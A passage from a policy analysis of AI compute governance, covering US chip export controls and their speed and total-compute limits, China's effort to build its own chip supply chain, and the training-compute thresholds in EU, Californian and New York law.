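A score of 4,800 was close to the best available when Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020. Two years later it was under a third of an H100's score, and by 2025 it was about 13% of the score of a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If the government keeps the limit at 4,800, it will gradually cover more of the ordinary products on sale, but raising it would let buyers get faster chips. The 2023 rule already covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card, and Nvidia brought out a slightly slower version for China. The same thing happened in the 1990s, when the law came to class workstations as supercomputers.

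Multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes stops a manufacturer from lowering the chip's score by quoting its speed for a different number format. But if developers learn to train a model on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, an H100 gives them about twice as many useful operations a second while its score stays at 15,800. Under MTOPS, by contrast, short-number arithmetic raised a computer's score without making it more useful to a weapons designer. Any formula depends on a guess about which operations will matter, and replacing a formula takes years. MTOPS lasted from 1990 to 2006, although critics had been suggesting alternatives since 1999.

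Chip designers adapt much faster than that. They know the formula and can improve whatever it doesn't limit, which was arithmetic speed for the H800, and memory and links between chips for the H20. A regulator can keep adding conditions, as the bureau did in 2023, but each one comes after about a year of sales under the old rules.

### Limiting the total instead

A speed limit also does not cap how many slower chips a country may buy. To match the 78-day GPT-4-sized run on 10,000 H100s, a developer would need about 67,000 H20s at the same utilisation. The larger cluster would be more expensive and harder to run, but it would be legal wherever the H20 was legal.

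The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, did limit the total computing power that most countries could buy. Its main purpose was to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries could buy nothing. Nearly everyone else, from India and Switzerland to Yemen, got a national cap on total processing performance equal to 49,901 H100s through the end of 2027. That many H100s would have cost about $1.25 billion.

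CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls this a shrinking allowance. The same total covers about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 of the later GB300s, and by 2027 it might cover only 6,400 chips of that year's standard. Those 6,400 chips would do as much computing as the 49,901 H100s, but a country's share of the world's computing power would shrink because everyone else is buying more. A cap on total performance therefore gets stricter in relative terms as hardware improves, whereas a cap on the number of chips would get looser.

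The caps had large exceptions. Any buyer could import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these did not count towards the national cap, so 30 such buyers could together have imported more than the cap allowed. Approved local companies could install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Approved American companies could put up to 7% of their own computing capacity in any one capped country. In practice the rule would have done more to steer chips towards owners that the US government could audit than to limit how many chips each country received.

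The Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, so no one found out how well its national caps on chip imports would work. The caps would have needed much more record-keeping than a speed limit does. To apply a speed limit, an exporter only needs to check the chip's speed on a data sheet and know which country the buyer is in. To apply a cap, the government has to add up every earlier sale, work out which chips have since moved or broken, and decide which country's total should include a chip that a company in one country rents to a company in another.

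### H200s and data centres abroad

The Trump administration has loosened the limits on direct sales to China, considering licences for H200s case by case since January 2026. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so its score is over three times the 2022 limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) objected that the policy would add to China's supply of high-end chips and make the rules harder to enforce.

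Actual sales have been modest. In December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. It still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to the end of October. By then, congressional leaders had agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would ban sales of chips as good as the Blackwells to China for at least 18 months.

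The resulting policy is closer to a time lag than to a fixed speed limit. In November 2026, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwells in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced chips. Such a rule would preserve an American lead, but the chips China could buy would keep getting faster.

Chinese companies can also use chips they are not allowed to import, by renting them in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access through the cloud a path of least resistance for companies under restrictions. CSIS cites a projection that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. That could power several hundred thousand H100s if all of it went to AI chips, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have capped the whole country at about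 50,000.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against this practice, and it took effect three days later. According to CNA, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company concerned is headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. The rule applies to new shipments, so by itself it does not remove chips already in those countries, and a Chinese company could look for a country the rule does not cover. The AI Overwatch Act also contains provisions against remote access.

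### How much the rules constrained Chinese developers

The most direct evidence that the controls have hurt comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In an interview quoted by ICLE, he said money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". ByteDance's plans in Malaysia also suggest it could not get enough good chips at home, although cheap power and land may have played a part. In early 2025, CSIS judged that China faced persistent shortages of computing power for running models, and that Huawei's chips were one to two generations behind Nvidia's.

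A chip shortage may limit the use of AI more than its training, because a company can train a model over a longer time but needs chips for every user it serves. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom ICLE also quotes, thinks that if the controls work, much of their effect is to reduce how much AI can run in China.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. It cites widespread smuggling and argues that more efficient algorithms and model designs are making progress less dependent on raw computing power. It also argues that countries will gain more from spreading AI through their economies than from having the best model first. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. The paper concludes that "any single point of control will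 be circumvented" and recommends using several at once, including limits on training compute and checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud.

Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies, so it mostly disagrees with the controls' supporters about how much that matters. DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against hardware limits than it looks. It used H800s that Nvidia sold legally because of a gap in the 2022 rule, so its success may be due to a badly drawn limit as much as to a weakness of hardware limits in general. American companies can also use efficient methods, and on many more chips. The evidence is consistent with the controls having raised costs and pushed work abroad, but it doesn't show how many months of delay they caused.

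Some of the ways around the export rules would matter less under a treaty. If Malaysia and China were both members, inspectors would count a chip in Malaysia regardless of who rented it. Individual chips would still be hard to control, judging by Goodman and colleagues' factors. An H100 costs about $25,000, fits in a suitcase and passes through many resellers, so it is much harder to track than the servers they already considered uncontrollable in 1995. Large clusters would be easier to find than single chips.

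Better algorithms would weaken a treaty that caps chips more than they would weaken export controls. Export controls are meant to preserve a lead. If a new method halves the computation a model needs, American and Chinese developers both benefit, and the one with more chips is still ahead. A treaty is meant to keep every developer below some level of capability, and the same method would bring all of them closer to that limit.

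## The concentrated chip supply chain and China's attempt to replace it

A government can deny a rival good AI chips only while it has the cooperation of the few firms that can make them. Firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States still dominate production of advanced chips and the machines that print them, but China is building a second supply chain outside those governments' control. It is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

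### The stages of an AI chip

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips but does not manufacture them. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints them on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into *dies*, the bare pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced dies, according to If Anyone Builds It, a website that publishes a draft treaty to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superintelligence. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants run. (The nanometre figure is a name for a generation of manufacturing. Lower numbers mean smaller circuits.)

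Making the finest layers of these dies requires ASML's EUV machines. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die and feed it data. SK Hynix earned 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures from Counterpoint Research in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Packaging then joins the die and the memory on a shared base, and TSMC does much of this work for Nvidia too.

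| Stage | Outside China | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (most AI chips) | Huawei, Cambricon |
| EUV machines | ASML (all) | A prototype that has made no working chip |
| Advanced dies | TSMC (about 90%) | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix (50%), Samsung (33%), Micron (18%) | CXMT, starting limited production |
| Packaging | TSMC and others | Several firms; CXMT is building an HBM plant |

Lithography would be the easiest stage to monitor under a treaty, because ASML's sales and service records would give inspectors a nearly complete list of EUV machines. But the same machines also print phone processors, so inspectors could not work out the number of AI chips from the number of machines. They could count AI chips better at the memory and packaging stages. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amount of HBM and their specialised circuits for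 multiplying matrices. It suggests monitoring EUV machines, HBM production, die fabrication and every later step.

### Why new suppliers take so long

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, with a budget of $12 billion, and began volume production there in late 2024. Memory plants also take years to build. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that XMC, a Chinese chipmaker, has been building an HBM line since February 2024 and that nobody has confirmed any output. The line is for only 3,000 wafers a month. CXMT, China's largest maker of conventional memory, is spending at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion) on a plant in Shanghai just to stack and package HBM.

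CXMT can afford it, since it made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Know-how is harder to get than money, especially for EUV. An EUV machine fires powerful lasers at tiny drops of tin tens of thousands of times a second, and the hot tin gives off EUV light. Ordinary lenses would absorb that light, so the machine steers it with extremely precise mirrors. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, less than 1% of the energy from the source reaches the wafer. Early machines cost over $100 million each, and many in the industry, including Intel, doubted that EUV would ever be profitable.

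ASML spent more than 20 years developing the light source with Cymer, an American company it eventually bought, and Trumpf, a German laser maker. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives some milestones. ASML's demonstration machines produced about 10 watts of EUV light in 2007, and Cymer's sources delivered up to 11 watts in 2012 and about 40 in 2013. A later generation reached 125 to 150 watts, still well short of what mass production needed. Current machines produce more than 600. The measurements aren't strictly comparable, but they show roughly how long the engineering took after the basic method worked.

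Suppliers also keep much of the know-how after a sale. Over 300 ASML machines, all older types, operate in China. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that their output would start to suffer after 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance.

### SMIC's chips without EUV

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has no EUV machines. It uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older technology whose longer wavelength cannot print the finest patterns in one pass. SMIC therefore splits a pattern into several coarser ones and prints them on top of each other, a technique called multi-patterning. Gregory Allen, an analyst whom ICLE quotes, says SMIC was selling seven-nanometre chips by July 2022 and perhaps a year earlier.

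SMIC makes the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, on its newest process, N+3. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Kirin 9030 and classed N+3 as a third-generation seven-nanometre process, about as dense as TSMC's N6, which dates from around 2020. The smallest spacing between its wires is 32.5 nanometres, tighter than the 36 in Intel's latest processors, but they call this comparison cherry-picked. Some press reports describe N+3 as a five-nanometre process, which overstates how advanced it is. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that the chip is still well behind foreign ones in efficiency.

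Every extra printing pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so the yield, or share of usable dies, is low. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* cites a reported yield of about 20% for Cambricon's AI chips at SMIC, compared with over 60% in test runs of TSMC's much more advanced two-nanometre process. Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, Huawei's AI processors.

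Nobody outside China seems to know how many advanced wafers it makes. Nikkei's sources give a figure in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). A Taiwanese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, has a second, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* models a third, for SMIC alone:

| Source | Starting point (wafers a month) | Target or forecast |
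|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, in TrendForce | Under 20,000 in early 2026 | 100,000 within one to two years |
| Wall Street Journal, in 聯合新聞網 | About 30,000 in 2025 | Over 500,000 by 2030 |
| SemiAnalysis | 45,000 at the end of 2025 | 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 |

The highest starting point is more than twice the lowest, though the sources may define "advanced" differently. The 2030 target is an ambition that Chinese officials and companies have strong reasons to inflate. Meeting it would require more than fifteenfold growth in five years with restricted access to equipment.

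### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

At a company conference in September 2026, Huawei said its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early and with double the performance. It promised successors in 2028 and 2029 (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). It also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

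Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. About half would be Ascend 950s. A year earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. That figure isn't directly comparable to the number of chips, since each Ascend 910C contains two dies.

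Counting chips also overstates how close Huawei is to Nvidia, because Nvidia's best chip is about four times as fast as Huawei's best. Epoch's estimate of under 4% accounts for speed. It also covers everything Huawei can produce by any route, including with foreign memory that it stockpiled or that smugglers brought in.

Some of the earlier output also used foreign parts. The analysis firm TechInsights found TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Analysts cited there think Huawei obtained nearly three million TSMC dies through an intermediary before sanctions closed that route. That number is rough because Particle.news only aggregates other outlets' reporting, but Huawei's past shipments are probably a poor guide to what China can make by itself.

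Epoch considers HBM the tightest limit for now. The United States banned sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, and no Chinese company yet makes it in volume. In October 2026, Reuters's sources said that CXMT would start limited production of HBM3E within about two months, with a yield of 20% to 30%. SK Hynix's yield is about 70%. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like HBM3, the previous generation, while Samsung was already selling HBM4. Chinese chip designers pay several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels. Huawei says it has developed its own HBM and sells a card with 112 gigabytes of it, but hasn't said who makes it.

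DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, instead blames a lack of advanced manufacturing capacity. He told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones, and that he expected the capacity shortage to last through 2028 and to ease after about five years. SemiAnalysis's modelling supports Epoch's explanation. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions a year, far more than Huawei is shipping. But SMIC also has to make phone processors and other companies' AI chips, so both shortages are probably real.

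### China's EUV machine

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government aims to make chips with it in 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Earlier target dates have slipped. CSIS wrote in 2025 that Huawei was reportedly aiming for five-nanometre production with EUV in 2026 and volume manufacturing in 2027.

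A separate Chinese company, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source in autumn 2026 and claimed an output of over 15 watts, while commercial machines need about 500. The company displayed the source without switching it on, and may have measured the output at the tin plasma, before some of the light is lost in collection. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that South Korean experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks the announcements may partly be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless.

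ASML's history is another reason for caution about 2030. ASML had demonstration EUV machines in 2007, but chipmakers did not use EUV for mass production until about 2019. China could move faster, because its engineers know that the method works and some of them have worked on it before. Even so, if China makes its first working chip in 2030, mass production would probably still be years away.

Chinese DUV machines could matter sooner. A Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion DUV machines to be tested in fabs, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). They are meant for making 28-nanometre chips. Immersion machines print through a layer of water, which sharpens the pattern, and SMIC's multi-patterning relies on them. Ahn is sceptical here too, because he recalls a similar Chinese claim a few years ago and has yet to hear of that machine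 in mass production.

### Equipment controls, the Match Act and Pax Silica

The United States has restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. It also limits the help Americans may give advanced Chinese fabs, and claims authority over foreign machines that contain American technology or were made with it. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Netherlands has required licences for some immersion DUV machines since 2023, but Chinese companies have kept buying other models. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC, another memory maker, have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion.

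Senators from both parties introduced the Match Act in April 2026 to close such gaps. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Senate version, which would give American officials 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90, to persuade allies to adopt comparable controls. If they failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign companies itself. Repairs and software updates at named Chinese plants would need a licence, which the department would normally refuse.

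Congress has since weakened the part about maintenance. ASML and other foreign suppliers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban, Eastland reports. In early December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put the Match Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed this year's bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. In November the White House had offered technical comments on the Match Act without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

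Because Chinese companies already have the stockpiled machines, the effect of the Match Act will depend heavily on how often the Commerce Department grants permission to service them. The Dutch government considers the bill's reach beyond American borders unacceptable, and its foreign minister said during a November visit to Beijing that he wanted to stop it from passing. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that the restrictions would speed up China's development of rival machines. ASML has a financial interest in opposing them. It expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29% in 2025, and Dassen estimated that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15%.

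The United States is also organising the supplier countries through Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI and semiconductors. It announced a joint declaration on 12 December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. Ten more countries signed on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Pax Silica Declaration*. The founding group includes the home countries of ASML, SK Hynix and Samsung, but not Taiwan. Such a group could coordinate licences and share sales records under a treaty, but the Dutch position on the Match Act shows that members do not automatically accept American limits on what they sell.

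### Do the controls speed up a second supply chain?

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whom ICLE quotes, thinks that "China will win because of these restrictions long-term", unless AI has a decisive effect soon. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argues that the controls encourage Chinese competition in an industry that the United States dominates. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia or TSMC become customers of Huawei and SMIC, whose revenue pays for better factories. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised prices, which fits this account. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) argues that American sanctions had given the company a captive market.

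Supporters of the controls judge them by how many chips China makes. Allen says the controls held SMIC to the low tens of thousands of seven-nanometre wafers a month instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned. Epoch's 2026 estimate and CXMT's trouble with HBM suggest that the controls are still limiting production.

The October 2022 rules probably did not start the second supply chain, because SMIC was already selling seven-nanometre chips before then. Earlier American restrictions on Huawei may have contributed. China's government has also created part of the captive market. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told large AI companies that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026),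 an article in the state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who think the shift to domestic chips is irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, relaxing the controls would give China more computing capacity without preserving its dependence on foreign suppliers.

Thompson proposes selling China finished chips but tightening controls on the machines that make them. That would reduce demand for Chinese chips while making them harder to produce. It is a better way to keep the supply chain concentrated than controlling chips alone, but it would work only if Beijing let its companies buy the foreign chips.

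So far, the controls appear to have kept Chinese production small while making a Chinese replacement more valuable, though the second effect takes longer. If the Shenzhen team's 2030 date and Liang's five years are roughly right, the supply chain should stay concentrated into the early 2030s, at least for the best chips. CSIS warns against assuming that China will have to follow ASML's path. In the 1980s, IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography because optical methods seemed near their limit, but the industry kept using optical methods.

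### Inspecting a Chinese supply chain

With a complete supply chain of its own, China could ignore a foreign refusal to sell. Inspectors could still count its chips if China joined a treaty and let them in. They would do the same work at SMIC as at TSMC, and they would have few companies to visit. SMIC and a few plants linked to Huawei make or will make the advanced dies, and CXMT is the most advanced Chinese maker of HBM. Expanding to 500,000 wafers a month would require many fabs, which are large buildings.

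Some of the work would be harder than in Taiwan. China's fabs use DUV machines for ordinary chips as well as AI chips, so a register of DUV machines would be much less informative than a register of EUV machines. Counting wafers would also be unreliable while yields are changing. A fab that prints 10,000 dies a month gets 2,000 good ones at a 20% yield and 6,000 at 60%, from the same number of wafers. Inspectors would have to count the chips after packaging and testing.

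Satellite images don't show a chip factory's yield, so outsiders could verify it only if China gave them access. CSIS expects China to keep its capacity and yields secret, and thinks the United States might not discover major advances until one or two years after they happen.

A country might also join a treaty, build up its fabs and then leave. If Anyone Builds It proposes restricting sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, even between treaty members, because AI chips last only a few years but a fab can produce them for many. Today, if China withdrew, ASML could stop servicing its machines there, and Chinese output would begin to suffer within 12 to 18 months. Neither ASML nor the Dutch government would have this leverage if the fabs used Chinese machines.

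## Training-compute thresholds in law: limits written on models

Export controls apply to the companies that sell chips and chipmaking machines. Governments have mostly regulated AI developers through rules on models, and they use a training-compute threshold to decide which models the rules cover. The United States, the European Union, California and New York have each adopted one, though the US federal threshold lasted less than 15 months. A developer that exceeds a threshold takes on duties to report, publish or test, but none of the four prohibits training a larger model.

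### What each rule requires

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and reports on each model, report incidents | In force |
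| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

President Biden's order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required developers to report to the government any training run they planned above 10^26 FLOP, who held the model's weights, and how the model did in safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, but AlphaFold 2 would still have been under it. The order also required owners of computing hardware to report the location and capacity of any closely linked cluster with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers, or half as many on 8-bit numbers, and the order did not specify which format to use. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional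 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The EU regulates models with "high impact capabilities" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The law also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, according to the Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk.

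California's law took effect in January 2026. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no standards for these disclosures. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks.

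New York copied California's definition of a frontier model. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large ones will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original version also covered models made by *distillation*, which is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. An amendment in March 2026 removed that clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A developer may therefore be able to transfer much of a frontier model's ability to a smaller model that the act does not cover.

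The federal government could challenge both state laws. In December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Estimating training compute

Researchers usually estimate a language model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

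training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, or two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust each weight takes about four more. Some models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count.

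Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold but 38% of the California one, so the EU presumes that this model poses a systemic risk, while California law doesn't class it as a frontier model.

The other method is the hardware formula, chips × speed × time × utilisation. Meta reported about 30.8 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. At the H100's rated speed, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP if utilisation was about 35%, a normal figure, so the two methods agree reasonably well.

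Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware method. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, applies the EU's version of the method to each stage of training. One stage used 16 chips of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 10,674 seconds at 30% utilisation, or 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. For the larger model, the developers used a separate utilisation figure for each stage, as high as 85% in one, and got a total of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming 30% throughout would have given less than half as much. The choice made no difference to a model so far below 10^25 FLOP, but a developer close to a threshold could get under it by assuming lower utilisation.

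Outsiders can do either calculation properly only when a developer publishes the inputs. Meta published them for Llama, but OpenAI did not for GPT-4 or GPT-5, so every figure for those models is an estimate.

### Capable models below the threshold

Better algorithms keep reducing the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). That is less than a tenth of Llama's total and about a third of the EU threshold.

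Even a single company's newest model may take less training compute than the one before it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier. According to Epoch, this was because OpenAI gained more by giving a smaller model extra training in reasoning than by building a bigger one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a figure of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5. If that is about right, one of the best models of 2025 was under the California threshold. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, so the drop may have been temporary.

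Reasoning models also gain ability from computing work done after training. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, or produce many attempts and choose among them. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, because nothing has to adjust the weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B:

inference compute per token ≈ 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) = 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP

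A direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as much compute and may be much better, but the model's training compute stays at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Users would have to ask for nearly a billion of these long answers before inference used as much compute as training.

None of the thresholds in the table takes this into account. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer. The second model would be below even the EU threshold. Ansari also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to stay under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of earlier models, or expand a small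 trained model into a larger one. California and New York address part of this by counting the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other changes to an earlier model. That includes the compute used to train a model to reason, but not the compute it uses when reasoning for users.

A limit on chips would cover inference as well as training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that inference scaling may be manageable if reaching a dangerous level takes so much computing that only large, monitored clusters can supply it. The amount of computing required is unknown.

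### Hooker's objection and the first-filter defence

AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds are shortsighted. In Ansari's summary, she objects that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Thresholds also do not account for how people use a model after training, which can make it much more capable.

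Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that training compute is a crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to identify the few models that deserve a closer look. Other evidence, including capability tests, would then determine what the developer must do. Training compute suits this role because it is easy to measure and available early. Capability tests can't be run until a model exists, but a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it begins. Governments can therefore require a risk assessment before training starts, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes.

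The two positions are closer than they look, because Hooker's evidence mostly counts against relying on the compute number alone. A threshold should be judged by how serious its mistakes are. The developer of a harmless model that exceeds the EU threshold does some extra paperwork and can contest the presumption, but regulators may never examine a dangerous model that stays below it. The Commission can designate smaller models, but this power helps only if it hears about them. For the existing laws, Heim and Koessler have the better case, since the duties are fairly light and the usual alternative to a threshold is no advance warning.

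Their defence doesn't apply to a treaty that bans training above a threshold, because such a ban has no second stage. It would outlaw harmless runs above the threshold and allow dangerous ones below it. Four of the eight treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would set such a ban, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range that shows little agreement about where the danger begins.

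### Moving the number

Lawmakers expected the thresholds to go out of date. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) calls 10^25 an initial threshold, and the Commission can adjust it for better algorithms or hardware without a new law. It was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text. A proposal by Erben and colleagues, reported in Ansari's paper on hardware governance, would raise it to 10^26 and add regular reviews. If the compute behind leading models doubles every six months, as it did from 2010 to 2023, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a single increase to 10^26 would soon need another.

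California requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and others can verify. New York's new office will report each year from 2028 and can also recommend changes.

These reviews are likely to raise the thresholds, because the laws are meant to cover the most advanced models of the day. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) says its definition should apply to models "at the frontier". But if a certain level of capability is dangerous whoever has it, a threshold meant to prevent that capability has to come down as algorithms improve. The law's findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may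 need further legislation. A treaty to keep everyone below some level of capability would have to keep lowering its threshold, and its members would have to agree each time to forbid training runs that were legal the year before.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide how far to lower the training-compute threshold. Governments would give new models a broad set of capability tests. When a model matched an earlier one's results with less training compute, an expert panel would lower the threshold, leaving a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. But the model that prompted the change would already exist.

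### Limits on tested capabilities

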